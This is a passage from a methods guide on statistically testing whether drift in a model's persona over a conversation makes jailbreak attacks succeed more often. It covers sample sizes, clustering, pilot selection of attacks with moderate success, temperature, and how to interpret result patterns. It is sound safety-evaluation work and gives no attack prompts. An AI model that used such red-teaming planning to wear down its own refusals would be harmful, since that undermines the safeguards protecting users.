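n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁² ÷ K + σ₂² ÷ K) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here σ₁² and σ₂² measure the randomness in repeated answers to one request, and ω² measures how much the effect of drift varies between requests. Only the randomness shrinks with more answers. As an illustration, take ρ = 0.5 again, and suppose each request's chances of success in the two arms correlate at 0.8:

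| Answers per request in each arm | Requests needed | Answers needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 176 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 |
| 10 | 45 | 450 |

Having the model answer each request more times reduces the number of requests needed but increases the total number of answers. Under these assumptions, the test would need at least 31 requests, no matter how many times the model answered each one.

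Answers that share a conversation are also clustered. If all 290 requests followed the same grief conversation, the experiment would measure the effect of that conversation rather than of grief conversations in general. The simplest solution is to give each request its own matched pair of conversations. If several requests share a pair, the analysis should resample whole groups of answers rather than single answers. The software described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can do this when a single grouping accounts for all the dependence among answers.

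Few studies plan this way. Machado and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on language model safety and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse success rates in more depth.

The mediation test needs more data than the main comparison because it compares two differences. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* notes that medical trials testing whether two treatments interact likewise often need four times the usual sample. In the invented capping example, detecting the fall in the drift effect from 10 points to 2 would take about 850 independent trials in each of four conditions. It would make sense to run the mediation test only if the main comparison finds an effect.

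### Floors, ceilings and temperature

Bare requests may never succeed in either condition, as in Park and colleagues' tests. Zero successes in 50 independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and zero in 290 with a rate of up to about 1%. An attack that already works nearly every time leaves little room for an increase. Park and colleagues analysed Llama-2-13B more closely partly because its default success rate of 14% avoided both problems.

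The researchers should run a small pilot to choose an attack that succeeds perhaps 20% to 50% of the time after neutral conversations. The pilot needs different requests from the main experiment, because the chosen attack's success rate in the pilot may be partly due to chance.

Testing at temperature zero can also hide the effect of drift. If drift raises the chance of compliance from 20% to 30%, refusal is still the more likely response, so the model may refuse in both conditions. Sampling several answers to each prompt at an ordinary temperature would detect such changes better. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

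### How to interpret the results

These invented success rates for the fixed attack show the main possibilities:

| No conversation | Neutral | Drift | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30% | The drift conversation helps the attack |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | Conversation or length helps, but drift adds nothing |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | Neutral conversation protects the model, and drift removes the protection |
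| 20% | 20% | 20% | No sign of an effect |
| 20% | 20% | 12% | The drift conversation strengthens refusal |

The first pattern would support the hypothesis if human labels confirmed it and it held for more than a few conversations. It would support the stronger claim, that drift causes the effect, only if capping also removed most of the difference. The third pattern is easy to miss without a neutral conversation for comparison, because the rate after drift is the same as the rate with no conversation.

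The second pattern doesn't prove that length is responsible, since both conversations also contain friendly exchanges and earlier help. Researchers would isolate length by comparing short and long versions of the neutral conversation. If jailbreak success rose with length, and rose equally in drift conversations, length alone would be the best explanation. The effect of length may differ between models, because Hadeliya and colleagues found that added text made one model refuse more often and another less often.

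The fourth pattern counts against the hypothesis only if drift occurred and the estimate is precise enough. With 290 independent trials per arm and a success rate of 20% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6.5 to +6.5 percentage points, so a rise of six points would still be possible. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,370 trials per arm.

For experiments of this kind, Kaplan also recommends checking that two independent samples from the same condition differ only by chance, and that a change of known strength produces a measurable difference. Here, the known change could be assigned roles that move the model different distances from its default. If even those roles didn't change the attack's success, a null result for natural drift would be weak evidence about conversations and would more likely reflect the choice of attack. Models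 that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning on and off, because reasoning can hide a change, as it did in Kaplan's experiments.
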